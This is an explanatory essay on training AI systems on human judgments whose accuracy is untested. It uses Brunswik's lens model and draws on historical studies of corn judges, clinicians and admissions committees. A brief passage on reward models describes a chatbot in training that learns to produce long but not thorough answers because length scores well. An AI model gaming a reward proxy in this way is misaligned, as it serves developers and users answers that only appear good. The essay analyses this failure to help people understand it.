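# Human judgments as training targets when the judges' expertise has not been tested

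## What a model fitted to human judgments learns

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. Hospital software learns to grade X-rays from radiologists' grades, and a chatbot learns which answers to prefer from raters who marked the better of two. In machine learning, the ground truth label is the answer treated as correct during training. When developers have no measurement to use, that label is a person's opinion. They may have chosen the person for a credential, long experience or reputation, but often nobody has checked whether the person's opinions match what happens in the world. Unverified expertise is expertise that people infer without such a test.

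A model trained only on human judgments learns to imitate the judge. Close agreement between the two shows that the model is a good copy, but it is not evidence that the judge was right, because a mistaken judge can be just as easy to copy. Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1950s, when they began to fit regression equations to clinicians' assessments of patients. By 1964 they had an equation that separates how well the model copies the judge from how accurate the judge is. Most of their reasoning applies to present-day AI with little change.

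Suppose a greengrocer scores melons from 1 to 10 for sweetness without cutting them, using cues such as weight, smell and the shine of the rind. Each score is a judgment. The criterion, which the judgment is meant to track, is the sugar content measured after the melon is cut. Reliability is how far judgments agree with each other, either between two greengrocers or between one greengrocer's scores on different days. Validity is how far the scores track the measured sugar content. If shine has nothing to do with sugar, a greengrocer who goes by shine alone can give each melon the same score both times, with perfect reliability and no validity. Reliability therefore doesn't guarantee validity, although randomness in the scores does limit how valid they can be.

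Developers train a reward model on human ratings or comparisons, then use its scores to train another model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the preference label used in RLHF as "a situated record of comparative judgment". In other words, the label records a rater's judgment without measuring the quality being judged.

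### Brunswik's lens

Psychologists compare judgments with a criterion using Egon Brunswik's lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik wanted to know how people perceive things they can't access directly, such as the true size of a distant object, from cues that are each unreliable. In a 1952 passage reprinted in *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005), he compared this process to a convex lens that brings rays scattered from a light source together again at a second point. The light source is the criterion, the lens is the set of cues, and the second point is the judgment.

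Every cue therefore has a correlation with the criterion, which Brunswik called "ecological validity", and another with the judgment. A melon's weight might correlate strongly with its sugar content and hardly at all with the greengrocer's score. Overall accuracy is the correlation between judgments and criterion over many cases. Brunswik called this achievement, and later writers label it r_a. He insisted on many cases because a single correct or incorrect judgment shows very little when the cues are fallible.

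Kenneth Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik, extended the model beyond perception research in 1955. His student Todd had asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. He also fitted a regression model to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients and tested it on the other 39. The median correlation between the models' predictions and the clinicians' own estimates for those other patients was 0.85. This shows that the models copied the clinicians well, but not how accurate the clinicians were.

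### Policy capturing and judgment analysis

The procedure has changed little since then. An analyst describes each case in numbers, using the same list of cues, and the judge rates every case. The analyst then fits a linear regression that predicts the judgments from the cues, which gives one weight per cue. This set of weights is the model of the judge. Goldberg (1970) reports in *Man Versus Model of Man* that it is also called the judge's "policy". If the analyst also has the criterion for each case, they can fit a second regression that predicts the criterion from the same cues and compare the two.

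Many studies do not include the further regression. Dhami and Ayton's work on bail decisions in Britain, which Dhami and Mumpower use as their worked example, is a careful study of the judges' decisions alone. The researchers posted 41 hypothetical cases to 81 judges. Each case had nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven cases were duplicates, which showed whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. The researchers left another seven out of the fitting to test the models' predictions. Because the cases were hypothetical, there were no outcomes to compare with the decisions.

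In the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*, the psychologist Thomas Stewart reserves "policy capturing" for one-sided work of this kind and "judgment analysis" for work that models the criterion too. Many researchers still use the terms interchangeably. Both go back to the US Air Force's personnel laboratory at Lackland Air Force Base around 1960, and their origin is relevant to reward models. Joe Ward, who worked there, recalls that the laboratory wanted to assign people to jobs to maximise their total value to the service. It had the mathematics to do this, but no figures for the value of any person in any job. Counsellors were making the assignments case by case. Ward and his colleagues reasoned that the counsellors "probably were doing something" to raise the total value, so they could fit regression models to the counsellors'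 decisions and use the predictions as the missing values.

A model fitted to human judgments is effectively a reward model. It predicts what people would choose, and an optimiser uses those predictions in place of a value that nobody has measured. The result therefore depends on how likely people's choices are to match that value.

### The equation of 1964

Two papers of 1964, one by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch and the other by Hammond, Hursch and Todd, put the lens model into algebra, and Tucker simplified the result in the same year. The derivation is short. Call the judgments Y_s and the criterion Y_e. Each regression splits its variable into a prediction from the cues and a residual, the part that the cues leave unexplained:

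Y_s = Ŷ_s + e_s

Y_e = Ŷ_e + e_e

Put both variables on a scale where their variance is 1. The standard deviation of each prediction is then R, the multiple correlation of that regression, and the standard deviation of each residual is √(1−R²). Residuals from a linear regression do not correlate with any weighted sum of the cues. When one multiplies out the correlation between Y_s and Y_e, the cross terms therefore vanish, and only the link between the two predictions and the link between the two residuals remain:

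r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Consistency, R_s, is how well the linear model of the cues predicts the judge's judgments. A greengrocer whose judgments vary with his mood has a low R_s. Predictability, R_e, is how well a linear model of the same cues predicts the criterion. It is a property of the melons, so if the outside of a melon is a poor guide to its sugar, everyone who judges from the outside will do badly. Matching, G, is the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high when the cues have similar weights in both models. Dhami and Mumpower point out that it can also be high when the weights differ, provided the cues overlap enough for one to substitute for another.

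C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, and it covers whatever the judge gets right that the linear models miss. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give two likely reasons for a nonzero C: the analyst left out a cue that the judge used, or the judge used a cue in a nonlinear way. The Rorschach study is an example of the first. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, their median correlation with IQ rose from 0.47 to 0.64. A linear model of the four inkblot cues could reach only 0.48. In most studies C is small. It averaged 0.05 over the 259 tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, though that average counts C as zero in the many experiments that didn't report it. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) drops the term.

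Now put the model of the judge in the judge's place, a substitution that researchers call judgmental bootstrapping. The model applies its weights in the same way every time, so its own R_s is 1. The factor √(1−R_s²) becomes 0 and takes the C term with it. G stays as it was, since the model's predictions are the very numbers that went into G. What is left is the validity of the model of the judge, r_m:

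r_m = G·R_e

Goldberg drew this consequence in 1970 and used it to work out when a model will beat the judge it came from. The formula no longer contains R_s, the closeness of fit between model and judge. An inconsistent judge makes the weights harder to estimate, so the analyst needs more cases, but once the weights are right, R_s does not affect how well the model tracks the criterion.

The lens model also applies to neural networks, because it does not require linear regression. For this reason, Hammond himself came to think he had overstressed regression. If one flexible model predicts the judge's average rating for every combination of cues, and another predicts the average value of the criterion for the same combinations, each model's residuals are still uncorrelated with the other's predictions. The same formula therefore holds once G, R_s and R_e are recomputed. Some of what C captured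 with linear models moves into G. A more powerful learner thus copies more of the judge, including both valid intuitions and mistakes that a linear model would have missed.

### Two judges with equally good copies

Ada and Ben, both greengrocers, score the same melons. The cues predict sugar with R_e = 0.6, both judges have an R_s of 0.8, and C is zero. Ada's cue weights are close to those that best predict sugar, and her G is 0.7. Ben relies mostly on shine, and his G is 0.1.

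| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, R_s (fit between model and judge) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Matching, G | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Achievement of the judge, G·R_e·R_s | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Validity of the model of the judge, G·R_e | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Each model accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in its greengrocer's scores, but Ada's model accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in sugar and Ben's for less than half of one per cent. An analyst who has the cues and the scores but no sugar readings can fill in only the top row of the table, and more melons would not change that. The usual check of testing each model on melons it has not seen would not help either, because it compares the model with more scores from the same greengrocer, so Ben's model would pass as easily as Ada's.

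Hammond, Hursch and Todd found something close to this in the first data to which they applied their equation. Grebstein had asked clinicians at three levels of sophistication to estimate the IQ of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. R_e for the cues was 0.79. The three groups did not differ in R_s or C, but G was higher in the more sophisticated groups. Without the IQ scores, the analysts could not have ranked the three sets of models, which fitted their judges about equally well.

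In a sample of 29 clinical psychologists, Goldberg found no relation between a judge's consistency (R_s) and accuracy, and he saw no obvious way to identify the best judge without a criterion. Resemblance to colleagues was also a poor guide. Models of the judges closest to the group average did about as well as the average, while models of the judges who departed from it did either much better or much worse. Karelaia and Hogarth provide some evidence that consistency is informative, since it correlated 0.42 with matching across their tasks. However, each of their data points is an average over all the judges in one task, so the correlation doesn't show whether any one consistent judge is accurate, and it is low enough that many judges could be consistent but inaccurate.

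The same objection applies to agreement between judges. Doherty and colleagues replace the criterion with a second person's judgments and obtain an agreement of roughly G·R_s1·R_s2, where G is now the match between the two people's models. The criterion no longer appears in the equation, so two greengrocers who both rely on shine will agree closely even if shine is a poor cue. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the same form of the lens model to test whether language models weight cues in the same direction and to the same degree as organisations do. A good match there is a match with the organisation's policy, which may or may not be good.

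### Why more raters do not cure a shared error

Developers often collect several ratings per case and train on the average or on the majority. To see what this achieves, suppose that a rater's score for a case is the true value plus two errors. One error, b, is common to all raters on that case. The other, e, is the rater's own and independent of everyone else's. Averaging k raters leaves b as it was and divides the variance of e by k, so the error variance of the average is

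σ_b² + σ_e²/k

If σ_b = 0.5 and σ_e = 1, a single rater has an error variance of 1.25. Averaging three raters reduces it to 0.58, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.26, of which 96 per cent comes from the error that all raters share. Adding more raters cannot reduce it below 0.25.

The b in this formula varies from case to case, as it does when all the raters overrate shiny melons. If they overrated every melon by the same amount, the lens equation would not detect the error, because, as Doherty and colleagues note, correlations do not reflect differences in means.

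Shared error also makes raters look better than they are, because making some of the same mistakes increases their agreement. If the true values have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to either kind of error, the ratings of two raters with the noise above correlate at 0.50 without the common bias and 0.56 with it.

In an insurance company's hiring data, the average of 16 managers' judgments was more consistent than any one manager's. Roose and Doherty, whose study Doherty and colleagues summarise, had 16 agency managers each judge profiles drawn from 200 case files, with 66 cues per file. On cases outside the fitting sample, R_s ranged from 0.45 for the least predictable manager to 0.70 for the most predictable, and was 0.74 for the average of all 16. Averaging would not have removed a belief about applicants that all the managers shared, whether or not it was true. In a 1965 passage that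 Goldberg quotes, Cronbach and Gleser warned that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some piece of information and weight it wrongly, a model of those judges will also weight it wrongly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the corresponding argument for chatbot raters. Passing moods that differ between raters average out as ratings accumulate, but if long exposure to distressing material shifts raters' preferences in one direction, aggregation doesn't remove the shift and the reward model learns it. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet.

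Raters can share an error because of how they read the question, as well as through fatigue or prejudice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) imagine a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The rater's answers are stable on retest, but they rate informativeness, which is not what the developer asked about. Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the least consistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, so raters' inconsistency is evidently large enough to matter. But removing inconsistent raters selects for reliability, and the flipped verdicts are more trustworthy only if the remaining raters were also judging the right thing. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to establish validity before they argue about how to aggregate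 judgments.

### Prediction without description

The weights in a model of a judge may not describe how the judge thinks. Paul Hoffman, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, gave an early warning about this in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), whose title borrows a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph of it. A regression model describes a judge somewhat as a chemical formula describes a crystal. It can be correct at its own level without specifying the inner structure. Hoffman gives the example of a judge whose ratings follow the sum X + Y. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts those ratings equally well (for positive scores), so the ratings can't show which formula the judge uses. He wrote that even perfect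 prediction would not mean that anyone had "discovered" the mental process.

Hoffman's own data gave the warning some support. Two people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, and each then divided 100 points among the nine to show how much each had counted. A linear model correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. The model predicted the first judge better, but that judge's stated weights were further from the fitted ones. In another study, a psychologist explained how he rated sociability from eight personality scores, using thresholds and pairs of scores that counted only in combination. Hoffman built a model from that explanation, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91.

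These are single cases, as Hoffman admitted, and later work has found more self-knowledge among judges. When Reilly and Doherty showed eleven accounting students the fitted weights of all forty participants in a study of job choice, seven picked out their own, so recognising one's policy seems to be easier than stating it.

When a language model is used as a judge, researchers can directly examine how it encodes the cues of a text, whereas with a human judge they have to infer the use of cues from the judgments. *Represented but misread* (2026) splits the judge's half of the lens into two lenses, one in which the model encodes the cues internally and another in which it turns that encoding into an answer.

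The paramorphic caution matters in practice for reward models. Suppose that raters reward thorough answers, and that thorough answers in the training data are mostly long. A reward model that relies on length will predict those raters' judgments well, both on the old answers and on new ones of the same kind. Its scores will stop matching their judgments once the chatbot in training starts to produce answers that are long but not thorough. Training encourages such answers because they score well.

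## Corn judges in Iowa, 1904 to 1923

In the early 1900s, Iowa farmers chose which ears of corn to save from one harvest and plant the next spring. They could not see how much corn an ear's kernels would produce, so they went by its looks, as did the judges at corn shows. In 1917 H. D. Hughes, the professor of farm crops at Iowa State College, published a study of such judgments. It contains the earliest model of a judge that Armstrong describes in his history of the method in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001), and it came almost forty years before Hammond's work on the Rorschach test. By 1917 experimenters had spent more than a decade planting good-looking ears and weighing the harvest, so the judges' standard could be compared with actual yields.

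### Holden's scorecard

Much of that standard came from Perry Holden, an agronomist who moved from Illinois to Iowa State College around 1902. According to Brown's *Hybrid Corn*, the farm editor Henry Wallace, the state's grain dealers and a few farmers helped pay his salary of $4,000 a year. Holden ran an annual short course on how to judge corn and rank a sample of ten ears, and he toured the state by train giving lectures. Mosher, who also lectured on these tours, reprints figures of 570 stops and 110,163 listeners for 1905 alone in *Contributions of Corn Yield Tests* (1962). The lecturers mainly advised sprouting kernels from each ear in a box and discarding any ear that failed. This was a real test of the seed, but Holden relied on appearance to choose among the ears that passed.

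His scorecard rated features such as ear length and kernel size. Marcus writes in *Comment* that the standard even included "cheerfulness". A corn scorecard divided quality into separate items and assigned points to each, like the rubrics that experts now write for grading chatbots.

There was a reason for most of the items. Wallace and Bressman (1923), in *Corn and Corn-Growing*, describe the early ideal as an ear ten inches long and seven and a half inches around, with 18 to 22 rows of deep kernels packed tightly from butt to tip. Such an ear held a lot of grain. Straight rows meant uniform kernels, which a planting machine could drop evenly, and a large germ meant more oil and protein. But these are mostly reasons to want such an ear at harvest. It is good seed only if its offspring turn out as well, and farmers assumed they would, having seen offspring resemble their parents in the rest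 of their work.

Holden stated the assumption in his 1910 rules for judges, writing that the best ear for seed "is also the best ear for the show". He defined the best ear as the one that would give the greatest profit per acre year after year, so looks mattered to him only as a guide to the crop. He warned that prizes for "fancy points" would do damage by setting wrong standards. In a booklet for boys entering corn contests, *Farm Journal* likewise promised that the system for growing the best ears would also bring the heaviest yield and the greatest profit.

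By about 1900, Wallace and Bressman explain, hundreds of competing samples were almost equally good on the original card, and judges needed another way to tell them apart. They began to prefer kernels with a rough, dented crown. Exhibitors went to shows to learn what the judges liked, and one who hoped to win might sort through 50,000 or 100,000 ears to find his sample. This was very strong selection for the judges' approval.

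### Planting the prize ears

In 1904 the editor's teenage grandson, Henry A. Wallace, later US vice-president, planted 33 of the finest ears he could find, each in its own row. Marcus writes that some rows yielded abundantly and others almost nothing. Wallace had no plain ears for comparison and only one row for each fine one, so he couldn't conclude that looks were useless. But he found that ears a judge would have rated much alike could differ greatly in yield.

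Holden's own programme then produced similar evidence. In the county variety tests, extension staff grew farmers' seed on the county farm to demonstrate the value of choosing seed by Holden's criteria. Over the seven years after 1906, however, the corn that yielded best often did not meet those criteria.

Experiment stations elsewhere tested the features one at a time. *Ear Type Selection and Yield in Corn* (Olson, Bull and Hayes, 1918) summarises the longest series of tests, by Williams and Welton. Over ten years, long ears outyielded short ones by 1.39 bushels an acre, but Williams and Welton thought plots of identical seed might have differed by as much. Bare tips made a difference of about a third of a bushel. Show judges preferred rough kernels, but smooth ones yielded 1.76 bushels more. In *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (1917), Love and Wentz found that only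 the circumference of the ear had any significant relation to yield. They concluded that the points on a scorecard were "entirely for show purposes" and that the only way left to find high-yielding seed was to plant it and measure the offspring.

The most direct test of a whole scorecard comes from Minnesota's experiment station, which scored 314 ears of one variety and then planted them over eight seasons, one ear to a row. Olson and colleagues correlated each ear's score and measurements with the yield of its row, after adjusting for good and bad years.

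| Feature of the seed ear | Points on the card | Correlation with yield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ear's weight that is grain | 20 | +0.157 |
| Resemblance to the variety | 15 | +0.033 |
| Uniformity of kernels | 10 | +0.048 |
| Tip | 5 | +0.030 |
| Butt | 5 | +0.006 |
| Length | measured separately | +0.098 |
| Weight | measured separately | +0.047 |
| Circumference | measured separately | −0.052 |
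| Total score | 100 | +0.119 |

The other 45 points were for maturity and the form of the ear, for which Olson and colleagues give no correlation. The total score accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variance in yield. This probably understates the card's value for ordinary corn, because the station had already picked these ears for their looks, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. This is less of a problem in the trials where Olson and colleagues planted deliberately contrasting types of ear. The ears closest to the show ideal ranked second in yield of eight types at the main site in 1914 and tenth of twelve in 1915. In 1916 they ranked eighth in one set of plots and third in the other.

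Even the few promising features did not predict yield consistently across studies. Circumference, the one useful feature in Love and Wentz's data, had a slightly negative correlation with yield in Minnesota. The share of grain, the best predictor in Minnesota, had a slightly negative correlation with yield in Love and Wentz's data.

Corn pollinates in the open, so a farmer who picks a fine ear knows nothing about its male parent. Wallace and Bressman add that most of what determines a corn plant's yield does not show in the shape of the ear or the type of kernel. Even a skilled judge therefore had little useful information about yield when he examined an ear.

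### A model of the corn judge

According to Armstrong, experts of the time rated corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop. Hughes had them rate 500 ears, and they agreed substantially with one another. He then built a model of a typical expert, and its predictions correlated closely with the judges' ratings but only slightly with the actual yield. He also found from the model that the experts gave too much weight to ear length.

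Henry A. Wallace returned to this work in 1923 in a paper called *What is in the corn judge's mind?* The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor had systematically observed manual jobs, but not jobs that involve thinking. Wallace concluded from Hughes's studies that those could be studied too. Armstrong gives no weights or correlations for either man's work, so it is unclear what "closely" means here or how small the correlation with yield was.

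Etheridge (1921) gave a conflicting account of what Hughes found. In *Characters Connected With the Yield of the Corn Plant*, a review of a dozen years of experiments, he wrote that Hughes believed his first year's results showed a close correlation between yield and the features favored on the scorecard. The two accounts could both be right if later harvests gave different results, but neither Armstrong nor Etheridge says so. Armstrong's account fits better with the other experiments. It also fits what Wallace, who knew the Iowa work at first hand, recalled in *The Civilization of Corn* (Wallace, 1930). He wrote that Hughes had tested several show strains of the same variety and found no particular relation between their performance at shows and in the field. Some strains outyielded others by twenty bushels an acre.

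If Armstrong is right, the corn judges, like Ben, the greengrocer who judged by shine, had a high R_s and a low G·R_e. Wallace recalled that judges whom Holden had trained at the college set the standard for the shows, which explains why the corn judges agreed with each other.

The excessive weight on ear length lowered G, but the Minnesota correlations suggest that poor cues, and so a low R_e, were the larger problem. If the eight features in the table were uncorrelated with each other, the best possible weighting of them would have a correlation with yield of

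R_e = √(0.157² + 0.098² + 0.052² + … + 0.006²) ≈ 0.21

and some of that would be chance. The features do overlap, since long ears tend to be heavy, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a judge with perfect weights would have been only a little better than the card, at 0.12.

Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' own predictions were, as Armstrong points out. The experts may have noticed something in the ears that the model left out (the C term), but if the model fit their judgments closely, this could have added little to their accuracy. If R_s was 0.9 and R_e was 0.21, a C of 0.05, the average Karelaia and Hogarth found, would add 0.02 to the judges' correlation with yield, and an unusually high C of 0.3 would add only 0.13.

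### Holden's two repairs

Holden kept the scorecard after the county tests went against it. According to Marcus, he changed the card to give some features more credit and others less, and began to concentrate on the kernels in the middle of the ear and ignore those at the butt and tip. Marcus adds that Holden sometimes blamed the show judges, saying they had often failed to follow his guidelines and so had chosen inferior corn.

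Blaming the judges amounts to saying that R_s was too low. If they had followed the card exactly, R_s would have risen to 1 and their validity would have risen to that of the card, a correlation of about 0.12 on the Minnesota figures. Closer adherence would have done harm where the standard favored lower-yielding corn. Judges who preferred rough kernels were, if anything, choosing the lower-yielding type, so applying that preference more faithfully would have reduced the yields of farmers who planted the winners. Armstrong argues more generally that when experts use invalid cues, making them more consistent can make their judgments worse.

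Changing the points was a more reasonable response, because it could at least raise G. But no choice of points can raise validity above R_e, and someone revising a card needs yield data to know which points to raise or lower.

Later scorecards did draw on such data. Wallace and Bressman printed one based mainly on Iowa's experiments, with "no fancy points". It gave 5 points out of 100 for length, and an ear needed to be only seven inches long to earn them. They warned that the right number of points for each trait depended on where the corn was grown. Where root rot was serious, hard, shiny kernels deserved 15 or 20 points instead of 5. The rich bottom lands of Indiana, however, seemed to favour a rougher, starchier type.

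Illinois adopted a "utility" standard for its corn shows, and Mosher compared it with the old one using records of a yield test in Woodford County. From 120 farmers' samples, he picked the ten that best fitted the old show type and the ten that best fitted the utility type. Over three years, the show-type samples yielded 2.4 bushels an acre less than the average of all 120, and the utility-type samples yielded 3.3 bushels more. The lowest-yielding sample had won a prize at the 1920 International Grain and Hay Show. This is the best evidence that some judgments of appearance could be useful after people revised the standard using harvest results. It is weaker than it looks because Mosher chose the samples himself from a test he had run, and he mentions no precaution against being influenced by the yields he already knew.

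### Yield tests replace the shows

The practical alternative to predicting yield from the ear was to measure it. From 1913 to 1915 Mosher grew corn side by side from the seed of farmers in Clinton County, Iowa, and picked out the most productive strain. Marcus reports that roughly 80 per cent of the county's farmers had switched to it by the early 1920s. A statewide Iowa Corn Yield Test followed in 1920, and Wallace names Hughes as its founder.

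Measuring yield was slow and expensive, which helps explain why people had judged ears by eye for so long. The Iowa organisers grew each strain in at least fifteen plots, spread over the east, centre and west of the state. This cost about $20 a strain, and the farmer paid half. Wallace and Bressman thought that a yield test had to run for at least three years, because seasons differ. They also noticed that Iowa farmers whose corn did badly grew tired of paying and dropped out, so the three-year averages left out many of the worst strains. The Woodford County organisers avoided this by keeping every entrant in for all three years and announcing nothing until the end.

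The yield tests also let breeders show the value of seed that no judge at a corn show would have chosen. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by inbreeding separate lines and then crossing them, first won the Iowa test in 1925. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn rose from less than 10 per cent in 1935 to well over 90 per cent four years later, according to *90 years ago the beginning of hybrid maize* (Crow, 1998). The inbred parents were uniform but, as Wallace put it, "rather poor in appearance", and breeders kept them because their crosses had yielded well in earlier trials.

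## Clinical psychologists and the linear models that imitated them

Clinicians often never learn how their cases turned out, whereas Iowa's farmers could settle an argument about seed corn by weighing the harvest. Goldberg begins with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. If his estimates correlate 0.40 with what callers go on to do, the question is whether anyone could raise that correlation to 0.50 without collecting outcomes.

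Where outcomes were available, psychologists could already fit a formula to them. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared such formulas with clinicians, and the formula was at least as accurate in every one, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972) recounts in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. For the suicide centre, Goldberg proposed judgmental bootstrapping, in which a model of the psychologist makes the estimates in his place. People get tired, bored and distracted, so they rate the same case differently on different days, and this random error can only make them less accurate. A linear model removes the error, but it also removes anything useful the psychologist does that a weighted sum can't express, such as counting a cue only when it appears with certain others.

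### 29 psychologists and 861 test profiles

To compare a model with its judge, Goldberg needed a task with known outcomes. He used data that Meehl had collected with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a self-report questionnaire. According to *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2021), a tribute to Meehl, the MMPI became the most widely used measure of psychopathology in the world. Most of its scores measure how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder, such as depression or paranoia, and a few measure how defensively the person answered. Clinicians read a profile made up of eleven of these scores.

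Meehl had profiles of 861 patients whom seven hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. In the terms of the time, psychotic patients had lost contact with reality, while neurotic patients were disturbed but still in touch with it. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them still in training, saw only the profiles and rated each one on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task as a demanding test for a linear model, because clinicians believed that the two groups differed in the pattern of their scores, which a simple weighted sum should capture badly.

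Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the eleven scores, which gave 29 models of eleven weights each. He then used the lens-model equation to work out when a model should beat its judge. The model's validity is G·R_e, and subtracting the judge's achievement from it gives

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1−R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The model therefore wins when

G·R_e·(1−R_s) > C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

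The left side is the accuracy a judge loses by applying his weights inconsistently. The right side is the accuracy he gains from valid habits that a linear model misses. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The left side is then 0.072 and the right side 0.045, so the model should be more accurate by about 0.03. The psychologist would have been more accurate only if C had been above 0.13.

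| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighting of all eleven scales, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Actuarial formula using five scales | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a judge | 0.43 |
| Most accurate judge | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 judges | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a judge | 0.31 |
| Typical judge | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a judge | 0.16 |
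| Least accurate judge | 0.14 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than their judges, and no judge beat his model by more than about 0.01. But the typical gain in correlation, 0.03, was small compared with the differences between judges, whose correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. Choosing a good judge would have helped far more than modelling a typical one, though nobody could have identified a good judge without the diagnoses. Modelling the best judge would not have produced the best model. His model reached 0.42, while the best model reached 0.43 and came from a judge who had scored only 0.36.

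In practice an analyst would fit the model to some cases and use it on others. When Goldberg fitted the models to half the profiles and tested them on the other half, 25 of the 29 still beat their judges. When he fitted them to only 123 profiles, 23 did, and with 86 profiles, 21 did. At the hospital where the psychologists had been most accurate, models fitted to just 33 of the 200 profiles beat 18 of the 29 judges on the rest. A psychologist might therefore need to rate only a hundred or so profiles before a model could be used for the rest.

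Modelling the average of all 29 judges brought no gain, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. R_s rose from 0.77 for the typical judge to 0.89 for the average, which halved the left side of Goldberg's inequality to 0.036. C rose from 0.08 to 0.13 because, with less noise in the ratings, more of what the linear model left out was shared by the judges, and some of that was valid. The right side was 0.052, so the model lost more accuracy by leaving out this valid judgment than it gained by being consistent. A developer who trains on the average of many raters should likewise expect little further benefit from the model's consistency.

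### The hospitals' diagnoses as a criterion

The diagnoses were themselves judgments, which clinic staff based mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour and partly on psychological tests (Ganzach, 1998, *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*). For some patients, the staff already had the MMPI results when they made the diagnosis, and researchers call those profiles contaminated. If the staff and Meehl's psychologists misread the test in the same way, they would agree, and the psychologists would look accurate.

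Only three of the seven samples, with 300 patients in all, were free of this problem. The table gives Goldberg's figures for the typical judge in each sample.

| Sample | Patients | Did staff have the MMPI results? | Judge | Model of the judge | Matching, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 77 | No | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| D | 42 | No | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| E | 181 | No | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| A | 92 | Unknown | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
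| C | 103 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| F | 166 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| G | 200 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Averaged over patients, validity in the contaminated samples was 0.31 for the judges and 0.36 for the models. In the clean samples it was 0.18 for the judges and 0.16 for the models. The models therefore had a clear advantage only where the staff had seen the test. Among the clean samples, the models did better than the judges in two and worse in the largest. Goldberg marked the clean samples in his tables but drew his conclusions from all seven samples together, and the clean samples alone would not have supported those conclusions.

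Matching was also lower in every clean sample than in any of the others. The five-scale formula correlated 0.45, 0.46 and 0.27 with the clean diagnoses, compared with 0.39 to 0.56 elsewhere, so it did about as well as usual in two of the three clean samples. The lower matching therefore wasn't due only to the test containing less information about those patients. The most likely explanation is that hospital staff who had seen the MMPI read it much as the 29 psychologists did. But the hospitals may have differed in their patients, and three clean samples are too few to rule that out.

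### Graduate admissions and random weights

Dawes, who worked with Goldberg in Oregon, tried the method on the committee that admitted doctoral students to his own psychology department. According to Armstrong, the predictions of a regression on test scores, grades and other items in the file correlated 0.78 with the committee's decisions on 384 applicants. The committee admitted none of the applicants the model ranked in the lowest 55 per cent, so the department could have rejected more than half the applicants without reading their files and still not lost anyone the committee admitted.

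In 1969 the faculty rated 111 students who had entered the programme over the previous few years, from "outstanding" down to those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, while the model of the committee reached 0.25. A regression fitted to the faculty ratings, using three items from the file, reached 0.38 on students left out of the fitting. In his first account of the study, *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Dawes wrote that the committee had done worse than two of the usual measures did when each was used alone. He concluded that its attempts to assess applicants' other qualities had made its judgments less valid.

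The evidence about the committee is weak. Its rating scale changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students in that comparison, and with so few, the difference between 0.19 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance. The criterion was again a set of judgments, and it covered only students the committee had admitted.

In 1971 Dawes argued that models beat their judges because a decision maker follows valid principles poorly, and the model extracts those principles. A year later he quoted this explanation and added, "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered at all. For each task, an assistant built 10,000 linear models with random weights, choosing only the sign of each weight in advance so that every cue counted in the right direction. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974.

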